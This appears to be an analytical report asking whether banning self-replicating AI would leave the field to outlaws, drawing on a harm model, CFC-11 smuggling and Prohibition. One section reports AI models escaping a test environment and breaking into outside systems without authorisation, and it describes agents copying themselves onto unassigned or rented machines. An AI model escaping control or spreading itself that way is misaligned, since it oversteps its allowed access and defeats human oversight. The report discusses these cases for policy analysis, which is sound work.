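# Whether technology bans hand the field to the least scrupulous actors

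## What the claim says and what a ban on self-replicating AI would forbid

A common objection to banning a technology is that a ban stops only the people who obey it. Reputable companies, universities and careful governments would stop, criminals and rogue states would carry on, and the technology would end up with the people least fit to hold it. The best-known version is the slogan used by American opponents of gun control, that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Privacy campaigners borrowed the argument in the 1990s to defend encryption software, and since about 2023 people have used it against proposals to pause or ban the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence (AI).

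The early AI version of the claim was a response to campaigners who in 2023 wanted a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Opponents replied that any real pause would cover only some countries, and they predicted several effects. Illegal laboratories would start up inside the pausing countries and rent computing power abroad to avoid detection. The researchers who worried least about safety would take jobs with laboratories in countries that had not paused, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the pause would try to attract the industry in the hope of leaping ahead. Lawful laboratories would look for loopholes, such as building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently.

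GPT-4 and some details of the argument are long out of date, but the opponents' assumption that AI progress outside the pausing countries would slow somewhat still matters. They expected harm despite the slowdown, partly because less careful people would do the remaining work, and partly because computer chips would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause a burst of progress too sudden for anyone to correct mistakes. They objected to who would do the research and how, so they did not need to claim that there would be more of it.

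By 2026 the debate had moved to outright bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and supporters of such a ban had started using the objection themselves. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, uses it against a rival proposal to stop the building of data centres in the United States. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* describes a domestic data-centre ban as unilateral disarmament, because American companies could build elsewhere. Even if the US government stopped them everywhere, the paper argues, that would not stop Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which openly pursue superintelligence. ControlAI concludes that governments should prohibit superintelligence itself, and that a plan which leaves adversaries free to build it cannot work.

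Other critics of a ban begin with the benefits they think would be lost. In September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded to the superintelligence bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, began the statement with the medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families that he expected a ban to sacrifice (ITIF, 2026). This argument would hold even if every criminal and foreign government obeyed the ban, so it needs a separate answer.

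### Three claims inside the slogan

Someone who repeats the slogan may mean that outlaws' share of the activity rises, that outlaws do more of it than before, or that total harm rises. People switch between these claims without noticing, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

In this report, lawful actors are the people and organisations that would obey a ban, whatever their motive. Outlaw actors are the people, groups and states that carry on despite it. The term refers to conduct, not character, so it covers both a ransomware gang and a scientist who continues forbidden work because she thinks the ban will lead to deaths. Exit is the share of lawful activity that ends at home because of the ban.

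As a claim about share, the slogan is true. If 100 groups use a technology and ten of them would ignore a ban, the ban raises the outlaws' share of users from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, even though they are the same ten groups doing the same things. This rise is a composition effect, meaning that it results only from lawful users leaving. Nearly every law has the same effect. The law against bank robbery, for example, leaves only criminals robbing banks, and nobody takes this as a reason to legalise bank robbery.

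The claim that outlaws do more after a ban than before is substantive because it requires a mechanism. Lawful actors have to leave behind something outlaws can use, such as customers, trained staff or high prices. Growth of this kind is called entry here. It may be large in one trade and absent in another, and the slogan's wording is not enough to work out which.

Relocation is the share of the ended lawful activity that resumes in another jurisdiction. It is often miscounted as entry. A laboratory that moves to a country without a ban breaks no law there, and its staff may be the people who would have complied at home. Much of the 2023 argument concerned relocation, and the opponents added the premise that the people who moved would be the careless ones. That premise may be right, but it needs its own evidence.

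Only the claim about total harm would make a ban a mistake on the slogan's own terms. Outlaws can expand while total harm falls, if they add less harm than lawful actors stop causing. Total harm can also rise while the activity shrinks, if the part that survives is far more dangerous than the part that ended. Opponents of the 2023 pause had something like this second case in mind. In both cases, the comparison is with what would have happened without the ban, not with conditions just before it began, so the ban did not cause any expansion by outlaws that would have happened anyway.

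### What self-replicating AI is

An AI model is a set of files containing mostly parameters, the numbers set during training. A computer needs additional software to run it. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it type commands, open web pages, write and run programs, and look at the results before choosing its next step. Copying an agent is an ordinary technical job that engineers do every day. It involves obtaining the parameter files, finding another computer with enough memory and processing power, transferring the files, installing the software, starting the model and connecting it to its tools.

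Self-replicating AI is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other computers without a person making or approving each one. A file that sits unused on a disk doesn't count as a working copy. If the copies can do the same, their number can keep growing as long as more computers are available.

When a company gets more customers and starts more copies of its agent on servers it owns or rents, that is not self-replication in the sense used here. The company chose the machines, pays for them and can switch them off. Often a program starts the copies automatically, with no employee watching, but an engineer who set a limit of 500 copies on a particular cluster has approved that many there. The worrying case is a system that goes outside any such limit and installs itself on machines nobody assigned to it, whether it breaks into them or rents them with money it has obtained. The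 definition also covers an agent that someone launches with the instruction to spread as far as it can, because that person approved the launch but none of the individual copies.

A careful statute would have to settle harder cases than these. An agent with permission to start helpers on its owner's network might start some on a machine the owner had forgotten about. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, might contain no AI model and instead send queries to one running elsewhere. Such a worm copies only the small program that sends the queries, and whether that counts as an AI system copying itself depends on what "itself" includes.

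Self-replication also differs from recursive self-improvement and from breaking into computers, though people often discuss them together. Recursive self-improvement is AI that designs better AI, while replication produces more of the same system, and either can happen without the other. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that in 2026 models being tested at OpenAI got out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations without authorisation. These were intrusions rather than self-replication because, on MeriTalk's account, none of the models installed a running copy of itself on the machines it reached. Supporters of a ban make similar distinctions. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument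 because it cannot improve itself, replicate itself or resist being shut down, and lists these as three separate abilities.

### What the law forbids now, and what the proposals would add

As of December 2026, no enacted law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to forbid self-replicating AI as such.

Computer-misuse law covers part of this conduct. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the British Computer Misuse Act of 1990 both make it a crime to get into a computer without authority. An operator who sends out an AI system to install itself on strangers' machines is in the same legal position as the author of an ordinary worm. But both statutes depend on permission and intent. They do not cover an operator whose system rents its servers legitimately and pays for them, and a prosecutor would have a difficult case against someone who started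 an agent for a routine office task and never expected it to break into other computers.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing self-replicating AI. Its preamble mentions models that make copies of themselves among the risks of the most powerful general-purpose systems. Their developers must assess and reduce such risks, but the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include self-replication.

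Proposals that do name it have come from scientists and campaigners. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a set of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. One of them is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on limits of this kind by the end of 2026, and gave autonomous self-replication as an example. Neither text is binding. The word "able" in the Beijing wording would forbid the capability itself, so a developer could break the rule even if no copy ever escaped.

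The most developed bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes its main provisions. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, which the sponsors define as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on any system whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its legal existence.

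None of those provisions tests for copying, and being above or below the 10^25 threshold does not determine whether a model can copy itself or would try. Another clause could matter, though. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill would also outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and Schlangen identifies two of them, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to circumvent restrictions in order to hack into computers.

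The sponsors' publicity mentions several more abilities that worry them. In Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of their press release, Casar speaks of AI that can develop biochemical weapons. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the new department would supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Stan adds a system's ability to change its own functions, which the sponsors treat as a warning sign. None of these descriptions mentions copying, but that is only weak evidence that the bill does not name it, since the press material does not list all six traits. If copying is not among them, the hacking trait would still cover a system that can spread by breaking into other computers. Whether the bill covers a system that can spread only by renting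 servers would depend on how "could lead to" is read.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill is currently unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Washington is also worried about Chinese competition. Casar has since floated a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, according to Schlangen, but it would target recursive self-improvement.

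Two other drafts also seem not to mention self-replication. In the UK, lawmakers have proposed a ban on developing superintelligent AI through a private member's bill, which an individual legislator introduces without government backing. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter who told colleagues that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He was concerned with development inside the country, and ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft of 4 December 2026 by Hamza Chaudhry, would require independent safety testing before certain AI systems are used or deployed and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute's short description of the draft lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human controls.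 The last category would include a system that copies itself out of reach, but the description does not mention self-replication.

These bans differ greatly in how much lawful activity they would end. A law against letting an AI system copy itself onto unassigned machines would barely affect most companies, because they have no business reason to do it. The main lawful work it could restrict is research that tests for the ability. S. 5493 is much broader. On Schlangen's reading, it would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one precursor trait, and would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. He argues that it would already outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems, since the bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The ban on possession could also cover anyone who keeps a capable open-weight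 model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If so, a hobbyist with such a model on a home computer would have to delete it or break the law.

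## How to tell whether a ban leaves the world worse off

Whether a ban raises total harm depends on a handful of quantities, and writing them out as a sum makes it easier to see which ones people are arguing about. Start with the world without a ban. Let L be the amount of lawful activity in that world and U the amount of outlaw activity, counted in whatever unit suits the case, such as tonnes of a gas, laboratories or running computer systems. A unit of lawful activity does harm hL on average, and a unit of outlaw activity does harm hU. Total harm without the ban is

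L·hL + U·hU

Now suppose a government brings in a ban. A share d of lawful activity ends at home (exit), and the rest is work that the ban exempts or fails to cover. Of the activity that ended, a share m starts again in another jurisdiction (relocation), where each unit does harm hA. Outlaw activity grows by a proportion r (entry), so r = 0.5 means half as much again. Finally, k multiplies the harm from each unit of outlaw activity. It is above 1 if the ban makes outlaw work more dangerous and below 1 if the ban makes it less so. Total harm with the ban is

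(1 − d)·L·hL + d·m·L·hA + (1 + r)·U·k·hU

To find the change, subtract the total without the ban from the total with it. The lawful activity that continues at home appears in both totals and cancels out. Harm rises only if

U·hU·[(1 + r)k − 1] > d·L·(hL − m·hA)

The left side is the extra harm from outlaws. They would have done U·hU of harm without the ban. The ban multiplies that by (1 + r)k, and subtracting 1 from the multiplier leaves only the increase. The right side is the harm avoided when lawful actors give up d·L units. Each unit would have done hL of harm, but activity that moves abroad adds back m·hA for every unit given up.

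The liquor trade under Prohibition provides evidence about r, and what researchers do when their work becomes illegal at home provides evidence about m and hA. The factor k is harder to estimate, because having to hide reduces outlaws' skill and scale, but the loss of lawful research can leave everyone else less protected.

If a ban produces only a composition effect, r is 0, k is 1 and the left side is zero. Harm could then rise only through relocation, and only if m·hA were larger than hL. If half the lawful work moved abroad, it would have to be more than twice as harmful there as at home for harm to rise. An opponent of a ban therefore needs to show more than that outlaws are dangerous. A very high hU makes any response by outlaws very harmful, but it doesn't affect the result if the ban causes no response.

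The inequality leaves out the benefits of lawful activity. One way to include them is to subtract them from hL, which becomes negative if the benefits exceed the harm. Daniel Castro's complaint about lost medical breakthroughs is about these benefits.

### The same ban with two kinds of outlaw

In this invented example, lawful actors carry out 95 units of activity (L = 95), each doing 1 unit of harm (hL = 1), and outlaws carry out 5 units (U = 5), each doing 6 (hU = 6). A ban ends 90 per cent of the lawful activity (d = 0.9), and none of it moves abroad (m = 0). Outlaws expand their activity by half (r = 0.5), and each unit of it becomes 20 per cent more harmful (k = 1.2). The extra harm from outlaws is 30 × 0.8 = 24, and the harm that lawful actors stop causing is 85.5, so the ban reduces total harm.

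If each unit of outlaw activity does 50 units of harm instead of 6, and the other numbers stay the same, the extra harm from outlaws becomes 250 × 0.8 = 200. This is well above 85.5, so the ban leaves the world worse off.

| Invented figures | hU = 6, no ban | hU = 6, ban | hU = 50, no ban | hU = 50, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful activity | 95 | 9.5 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Outlaw activity | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
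| Outlaws' share of activity | 5% | 44% | 5% | 44% |
| Harm from lawful actors | 95 | 9.5 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Harm from outlaws | 30 | 54 | 250 | 450 |
| Total harm | 125 | 63.5 | 345 | 459.5 |
| Average harm per unit | 1.25 | 3.7 | 3.45 | 27 |

With the milder outlaws, the ban cuts total harm by about half, even though outlaws now do 44 per cent of the remaining activity and the average unit is three times as harmful as before. Anyone who looked only at the remaining activity would think the ban had made things much worse. Most of the rise in both figures is the composition effect. If the outlaws had not responded at all, their share would still have risen to 34 per cent and average harm per unit would have more than doubled.

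The outlaws' share rises from 5 to 44 per cent both when the ban halves harm and when it raises harm by a third, so the share can't be used to tell the two cases apart. The outcome here depends on how much more harm outlaws do per unit than lawful actors. With everything else fixed, the ban starts to backfire when they do more than about 21 times as much (hU > 21).

Relocation could also make the ban increase total harm in the milder case. If half of the lawful activity that ended at home resumed abroad and caused twice as much harm there as it had at home, the ban would not reduce the overall harm from lawful activity, and total harm would rise from 125 to 149.

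### When one release is enough

Adding up units suits harms that accumulate, such as pollution, but some things can do most of their damage after a single release. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A second importer a few years later would presumably have made little difference. Self-replicating AI would belong in this group if its copies spread faster than people could remove them.

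For harm of this kind, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 lawful actors each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a release in a given year, and five outlaws each have a 5 per cent chance. If one actor's release doesn't affect the chance of another's, the chance that nobody causes a release is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.95⁵, or about 28 per cent, so the chance of at least one release is about 72 per cent.

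A ban then removes all the lawful actors and brings in two more outlaws, for a total of seven. The chance of a release falls to about 30 per cent. The world is much safer, even though everyone still in the field is five times as risky as a typical member used to be. To bring the risk back to where it was, the number of outlaws would have to grow from five to about 25, or each of the seven would have to become more than three times as careless.

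A 30 per cent chance every year is still very bad. If nothing else changed, the first release would come after about 3.3 years on average, compared with 1.4 years without the ban. A ban like this delays the first release, and its value depends heavily on what people do in the meantime.

The independence assumption also matters a great deal. Lawful laboratories may well use the same software and safety tests, so a flaw that lets one system escape would let them all escape. In the extreme case, where the 100 lawful actors fail all together or not at all, their combined risk is 1 per cent. The total risk before the ban is then about 23 per cent, and a ban that adds two independent outlaws raises it to 30 per cent. Anyone who defends a ban by counting lawful actors should therefore ask how many separate chances of failure those actors represent.

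### The unilateralist's curse

Nobody in that example intends a release. Bostrom and colleagues consider people who act deliberately and mean well, and find that having many of them is still dangerous.

In their model, N agents can each carry out a project alone, and each wants to do so only if the project would be good for everyone. The project is in fact harmful, but nobody knows this. Each agent estimates its value with some random error, independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If p is the chance that one agent makes this mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is

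1 − (1 − p)^N

which climbs towards 1 as N grows. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who has overestimated the prize the most. The effect is large even for small groups. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the project's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and with four agents the chance that somebody does is about half.

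If a hundred conscientious laboratories each decide for themselves whether to run a risky experiment, there are a hundred chances for someone to judge wrongly. This weakens the assumption that a dangerous technology is safe as long as reputable people hold it. When a ban leads some of those laboratories to leave the field, it reduces the number of chances for error.

Agents can also reduce the danger without a law by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In a version of the model where a project is as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold for each of two agents is to act only if the estimated value is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. But only conscientious agents will raise their own threshold, so voluntary caution has the same weakness that opponents see in a ban, which is that it leaves the field to the least scrupulous.

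Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws as one remedy for the curse, provided that universal deference would remove it. They add that where no international law applies, deferring to national law only moves the problem to the level of countries, because the country that views the project most favourably is the most likely to permit it. This is a reason to worry about m in the inequality. Researchers can also agree to stop without a law. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could settle the safety questions together. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

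Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to all this. History might not have gone better if people had always deferred to the group, since much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer this objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a tendency to act alone could have been useful when the pressure to conform was too strong.

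Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

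That limit on the claim seems right. Ellsberg's leak could have turned out badly, but other people could have disputed it and responded. The record of successful mavericks is much weaker evidence about actions like Austin's, where nobody got a second chance to decide.

### CFC-11, a trade that a ban left entirely to outlaws

The ban on CFC-11 has raised lawbreakers' share of non-exempt production to 100 per cent. Manufacturers used the gas in insulating foam and chillers, but it destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production by 2010 for uses that let the gas escape. The treaty still allows factories to make CFCs as raw material for other chemicals, as *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* explains. Apart from such exemptions, any new production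 since 2010 has been illicit.

This case is simpler than the invented ones because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it. With hU, hL and hA all equal and k at 1, harm rises only if outlaws add more gas than lawful producers cut, net of any production that moves. CFC-11 is a good test of the composition effect, but not of the case where outlaws are many times more dangerous per unit.

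Some producers did evade the ban on CFC-11. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated global emissions of the gas from air measurements. Emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s and averaged 54,000 between 2002 and 2012. They should then have kept falling as old foam and equipment slowly leaked their remaining gas. Instead they averaged 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation may account for up to half of the increase, but Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was also making the gas without reporting it.

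Even after the rise, emissions were about a fifth of their peak, and much of what remained was leakage from products made before the ban. The illegal part is the excess over that leakage. A follow-up study, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021), extrapolated from earlier trends and put the excess at 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2018, or 5 to 11 per cent of the late-1980s peak. Its alternative estimate, based on an inventory of old equipment, was substantially higher. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) estimated leakage and the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere together, and arrived at an excess of about 23,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016.

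The peak is only a rough estimate of what emissions would have been without a ban, since manufacturers might have used more CFC-11 after 1990 or switched to something else anyway. But the gap is wide enough to allow for a good deal of error. If emissions had halved without a treaty, they would still have been more than four times the top of that range.

The production figures are less favorable to the ban than the emissions figures. Most of the new gas probably went into foam, which holds much of it for years, so emissions understate how much the illegal producers made. The follow-up study suggests 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes of unreported production a year between 2013 and 2018. Reported production in all developing countries combined peaked in the late 1990s at less than 50,000 tonnes a year, so at the upper end of the estimate, illegal production exceeded the legal industry's peak. The foam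 will keep leaking, and by the start of 2020 illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock of gas not yet released.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for some 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

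China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that independent investigators on the ground also found widespread illegal production, and that a government crackdown followed. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, roughly the level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for around 60 per cent of the fall, with a wide margin of error. Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall, and they rule out the pandemic because it came later.

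### What made the illegal production visible

Air measurements revealed a problem with the CFC-11 ban without anyone having to find a factory. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world, so stations far from any industry can measure how fast the total is changing. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell at a steady rate, and after 2012 the fall slowed by about half. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 per cent over the same period, which pointed to a new source in the north.

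Scientists could narrow this down at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where some of the air that arrives in autumn carries industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues found in 2018 that samples with more of those pollutants had also begun to contain more CFC-11 after 2012. Hawaii is too far away to give a precise location, so Rigby and colleagues used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where plumes produced growing spikes in CFC-11. They combined these readings with computer models of how weather carries pollution and traced the plumes to eastern China. Two separate measurement networks later confirmed that emissions had fallen again.

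The air measurements worked without any honest reporting by the producers or their government. Inspections alone would probably have missed the scale of the problem, since China's inspections in 2018 and 2019 found much less production than the measurements implied. The atmosphere held evidence from every illegal factory at once, and a ban on copying software between computers would have no equivalent. Even with the air measurements, scientists had not identified the regions behind the rest of the increase by the time emissions fell.

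## Who took over the liquor trade under Prohibition

Prohibition in the United States can show what happens when a trade passes to more dangerous people, which the ban on CFC-11 can't, because CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it. From January 1920 to December 1933, national Prohibition outlawed making, selling or transporting any drink with more than 0.5 per cent alcohol, with a few exemptions, such as medicine and communion wine. Opponents of bans have cited the result ever since, usually by pointing to Al Capone, who came to dominate Chicago's illegal beer business.

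### What became of the lawful suppliers

The legal liquor trade had been fairly ruthless itself. Ohio State University's *A Study of the Great Immoralities*, a reprint of a 1907 magazine exposé, describes Chicago brewers who had built far too many plants. A third of the capital in the city's 50 plants earned no dividends, so companies had to sell beer by almost any means to survive. Brewers aimed to open as many saloons as they could, and at least 80 per cent of the city's saloons had serious obligations to a brewery.

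After 1920 some brewers left alcohol altogether. Anheuser-Busch sold yeast and malt syrup, Coors made malted milk and porcelain, and Yuengling opened a dairy. Others switched to near beer, which stayed below the legal alcohol limit. They usually made it by brewing ordinary beer and removing the alcohol, so they had a lawful reason to keep brewing at full strength. According to The Mob Museum's *Bootleggers and Bathtub Gin*, racketeers corrupted some of these brewers. The racketeers also bought breweries and distilleries cheaply after the ban closed them, and hired the skilled workers who had lost their jobs there to make the same products illegally.

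Some lawful suppliers became outlaws. Chicago Crime Scenes' *Joseph Stenson Torrio's Silk Hat* (2008) describes how Joseph Stenson, a Chicago brewer, went into partnership with the gangster Johnny Torrio, who knew how to pay off the police. In November 1924 the Chicago Daily News called Torrio and an unnamed brewer the "twin kings" of commercialised crime in the county, and claimed that the brewer was so well protected that it was unsafe to name him. The Chicago Tribune named Stenson anyway. The Spectator (1961) describes the businessmen who worked with Torrio as upright citizens who were eager for the money.

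George Remus fits the gangster picture even less well. He had been a pharmacist and then a criminal lawyer in Chicago, and he noticed that the law still let doctors prescribe whiskey and druggists supply it. He moved to Cincinnati, close to many of the country's bonded warehouses, and bought distilleries and their stored whiskey. He also bought drug companies, whose permits let him withdraw the whiskey as medicine. His own men then hijacked some of the shipments and diverted the whiskey to the illegal market.

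Part of the supply also moved to countries where liquor was legal, although smugglers still had to carry it over the border. *Are underground markets really more violent?* (Owens, 2009) cites Canadian figures showing that whiskey cleared for export to the United States rose from 665,000 gallons in 1925 to 1.2 million in 1928.

Exits from this trade are therefore hard to count. A brewer who closed and one who went into business with Torrio both left the lawful trade, but only the first stopped making beer.

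### Who came in

Most of the new suppliers were small. The Encyclopedia of Chicago describes thousands of families making liquor at home and neighbourhood "soft drink parlors" selling it, alongside large organisations that brewed beer and imported spirits. The families were breaking the law, but hardly anyone would call them the city's least scrupulous people.

The men who ran the larger organisations were often young. Rutgers' *Prohibition Gangsters*, a review of a book on the best-known bootleggers, notes that nearly all were Italians or Jews who had come to America as children or been born to recent immigrants, and that most were in their twenties in 1920. A book about famous gangsters leaves out bootleggers who stayed obscure or got out early. But many of its subjects were too young to have had long criminal careers before the ban, so they can't all have been established criminals when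 it began.

Lombardo's *The Gem of the Prairie* traces the power of Chicago's gangs to long before Prohibition, when gambling and brothel owners paid politicians for protection and delivered votes. Torrio came from New York to protect a relative, the brothel owner Jim Colosimo, from extortion, and ended up managing his brothels. When reformers shut the city's main vice district in the 1910s, the two men reached an agreement with the mayor of suburban Burnham and moved much of the business there. Torrio had thus kept an illegal trade going through a crackdown before Prohibition began.

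Colosimo was content with his existing businesses and resisted Torrio's plans for a liquor syndicate, even while other gangs were dividing the city into territories. In May 1920 a gunman shot him dead in his own café. According to Lombardo, the suspect was Frankie Yale, a member of a New York gang, acting for Torrio. In this case the ban led to a more aggressive man taking over an existing gang.

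The historian Mark Haller studied bootleggers as businessmen. *Illegal Enterprise* (Haller, 1990) defines its subject as the sale of illegal goods and services to customers who know they are illegal. In his account, bootleggers usually worked through small, overlapping partnerships, with one man holding shares in several ventures. Like any other wholesaler, they needed capital, trucks, warehouses and customers. The Mob Museum lists lawyers, accountants, brew masters, boat captains and gunmen among the people they employed.

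### Why the trade rewarded bribery and force

John Landesco's study of organised crime in Chicago, written for the Illinois Crime Survey, is the best contemporary account of how this worked. Northwestern University's *The 1929 Illinois Crime Survey* reproduces the whole work, including chapters titled "The Beer Wars", "Terrorization by Bombs" and "Funerals of Gangsters".

In *Tennes as Vice Chief*, his Illinois Crime Survey chapter on the gambling boss Mont Tennes, Landesco explains that gamblers turned to violence because their business was illegal and they could not go to court over property rights. For a quarter of a century they had settled disputes by bombing, killing and arson, and rival factions kept gunmen on hand. From 1920, liquor dealers could not sue either, whether a customer refused to pay or a rival stole a truckload of beer. Owens adds that an illegal firm's employees are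 already breaking the law, so ordering them to use force adds less risk than it would in a lawful firm.

A family could distil spirits in a kitchen, but beer is bulky, and a brewery big enough to supply part of a city is hard to conceal, so its owner had to buy protection. The Spectator puts the hush money paid by Torrio and Capone's organisation at $30,000 a week, much of it handed over the counter of a downtown office to a queue of policemen, officials and Prohibition agents. Uniformed police escorted especially valuable cargoes.

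In the suburb of Cicero, the gang also used violence to secure protection. WTTW's *Uncovering the Roots of "Organized Crime in Chicago"* (2013), an extract from Lombardo's book, recounts how 200 gunmen arrived on election day to make sure people voted for the Republicans. In return, Torrio and Capone could operate freely, and they soon controlled 161 drinking and gambling places there.

Chicago was unusually corrupt, but other cities had the same problem. In Philadelphia, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, a grand jury found in 1928 that hundreds of police officers had taken bribes to protect bootleggers and illegal taverns. Twenty-four senior officers, on salaries of $1,500 to $2,500 a year, had accumulated $750,000 between them.

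The new suppliers were most clearly worse than the old ones in their corruption of the police. Brewers had lobbied and meddled in local politics before 1920, but they did not need to bribe police to stay in business. Police who took money from bootleggers also had less reason to enforce other laws against them.

### Did the new suppliers kill more people?

The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* reports that the homicide rate in large American cities rose from 5.6 per 100,000 people in the first decade of the twentieth century to 8.4 in the second and 10 in the 1920s. The popular argument that Prohibition caused a crime wave relies on figures like these, but almost two-thirds of the rise came before the 1920s. Cato blames the earlier rise on state liquor bans, wartime limits on alcohol and the first federal narcotics law. That is possible, but cities were also changing in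 many other ways.

The national murder figures are even less reliable, because before 1933 the Census Bureau counted deaths only in states that had joined its registration system, and new states joined almost every year. States that joined shortly before federal Prohibition had particularly high murder rates, so their entry raised the "national" rate even if murders had not increased anywhere. The criminologist Douglas Eckberg estimated the missing data in 1995, and his corrected series shows no dramatic crime wave.

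Miron (1999), in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, compared the national homicide rate with the enforcement of alcohol and drug prohibition over most of the twentieth century. Homicide was higher when enforcement was higher, even after he controlled for age, imprisonment, the economy, guns and the death penalty, and he concluded that the relationship was causal. Owens points out that Miron measured enforcement by federal spending and used uncorrected homicide figures. His result also reflects the drug wars of later decades, so it does not isolate the effect of alcohol prohibition.

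In a 2000 paper, Gary Jensen used the corrected national figures and still found that Prohibition affected homicide. In the passages quoted by Drug Policy Facts, a reference site, he finds that drinking increases homicide and that Prohibition and its enforcement do too. A ban can therefore lower the murder rate by reducing drinking and raise it by creating an illegal market. Jensen measured Prohibition by the number of states with dry laws, and like Miron he had only one national series, so anything else that rose and fell at about the same time could produce the same pattern.

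In 2009, Mark Asbridge and Swarna Weerasinghe avoided the changing sample by using Chicago police records, which cover the whole period. Much of the variation they found came from killings that the police had not connected with alcohol or the liquor trade. This weakens the claim that the beer wars were to blame for the city's murder rate, though it is hard to know how reliably the police of the 1920s recorded motives.

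Owens had a way to separate Prohibition from everything else happening in the 1920s. Thirty-two states restricted alcohol before 1920, at different times, and a few kept their bans after 1933. She compared murder rates in states as they went dry with murder rates elsewhere, using data from 1900 to 1936. Her estimates shrink as she allows for more of the other differences between places and years:

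| What Owens allows for | Murder rate under a dry law |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 41% higher |
| Lasting differences between states | About half that |
| Also urbanisation | 8% higher |
| Also education, immigration and other population changes | 6% higher, not statistically significant |
| Also changes common to all states in each year | Less than 1% different |

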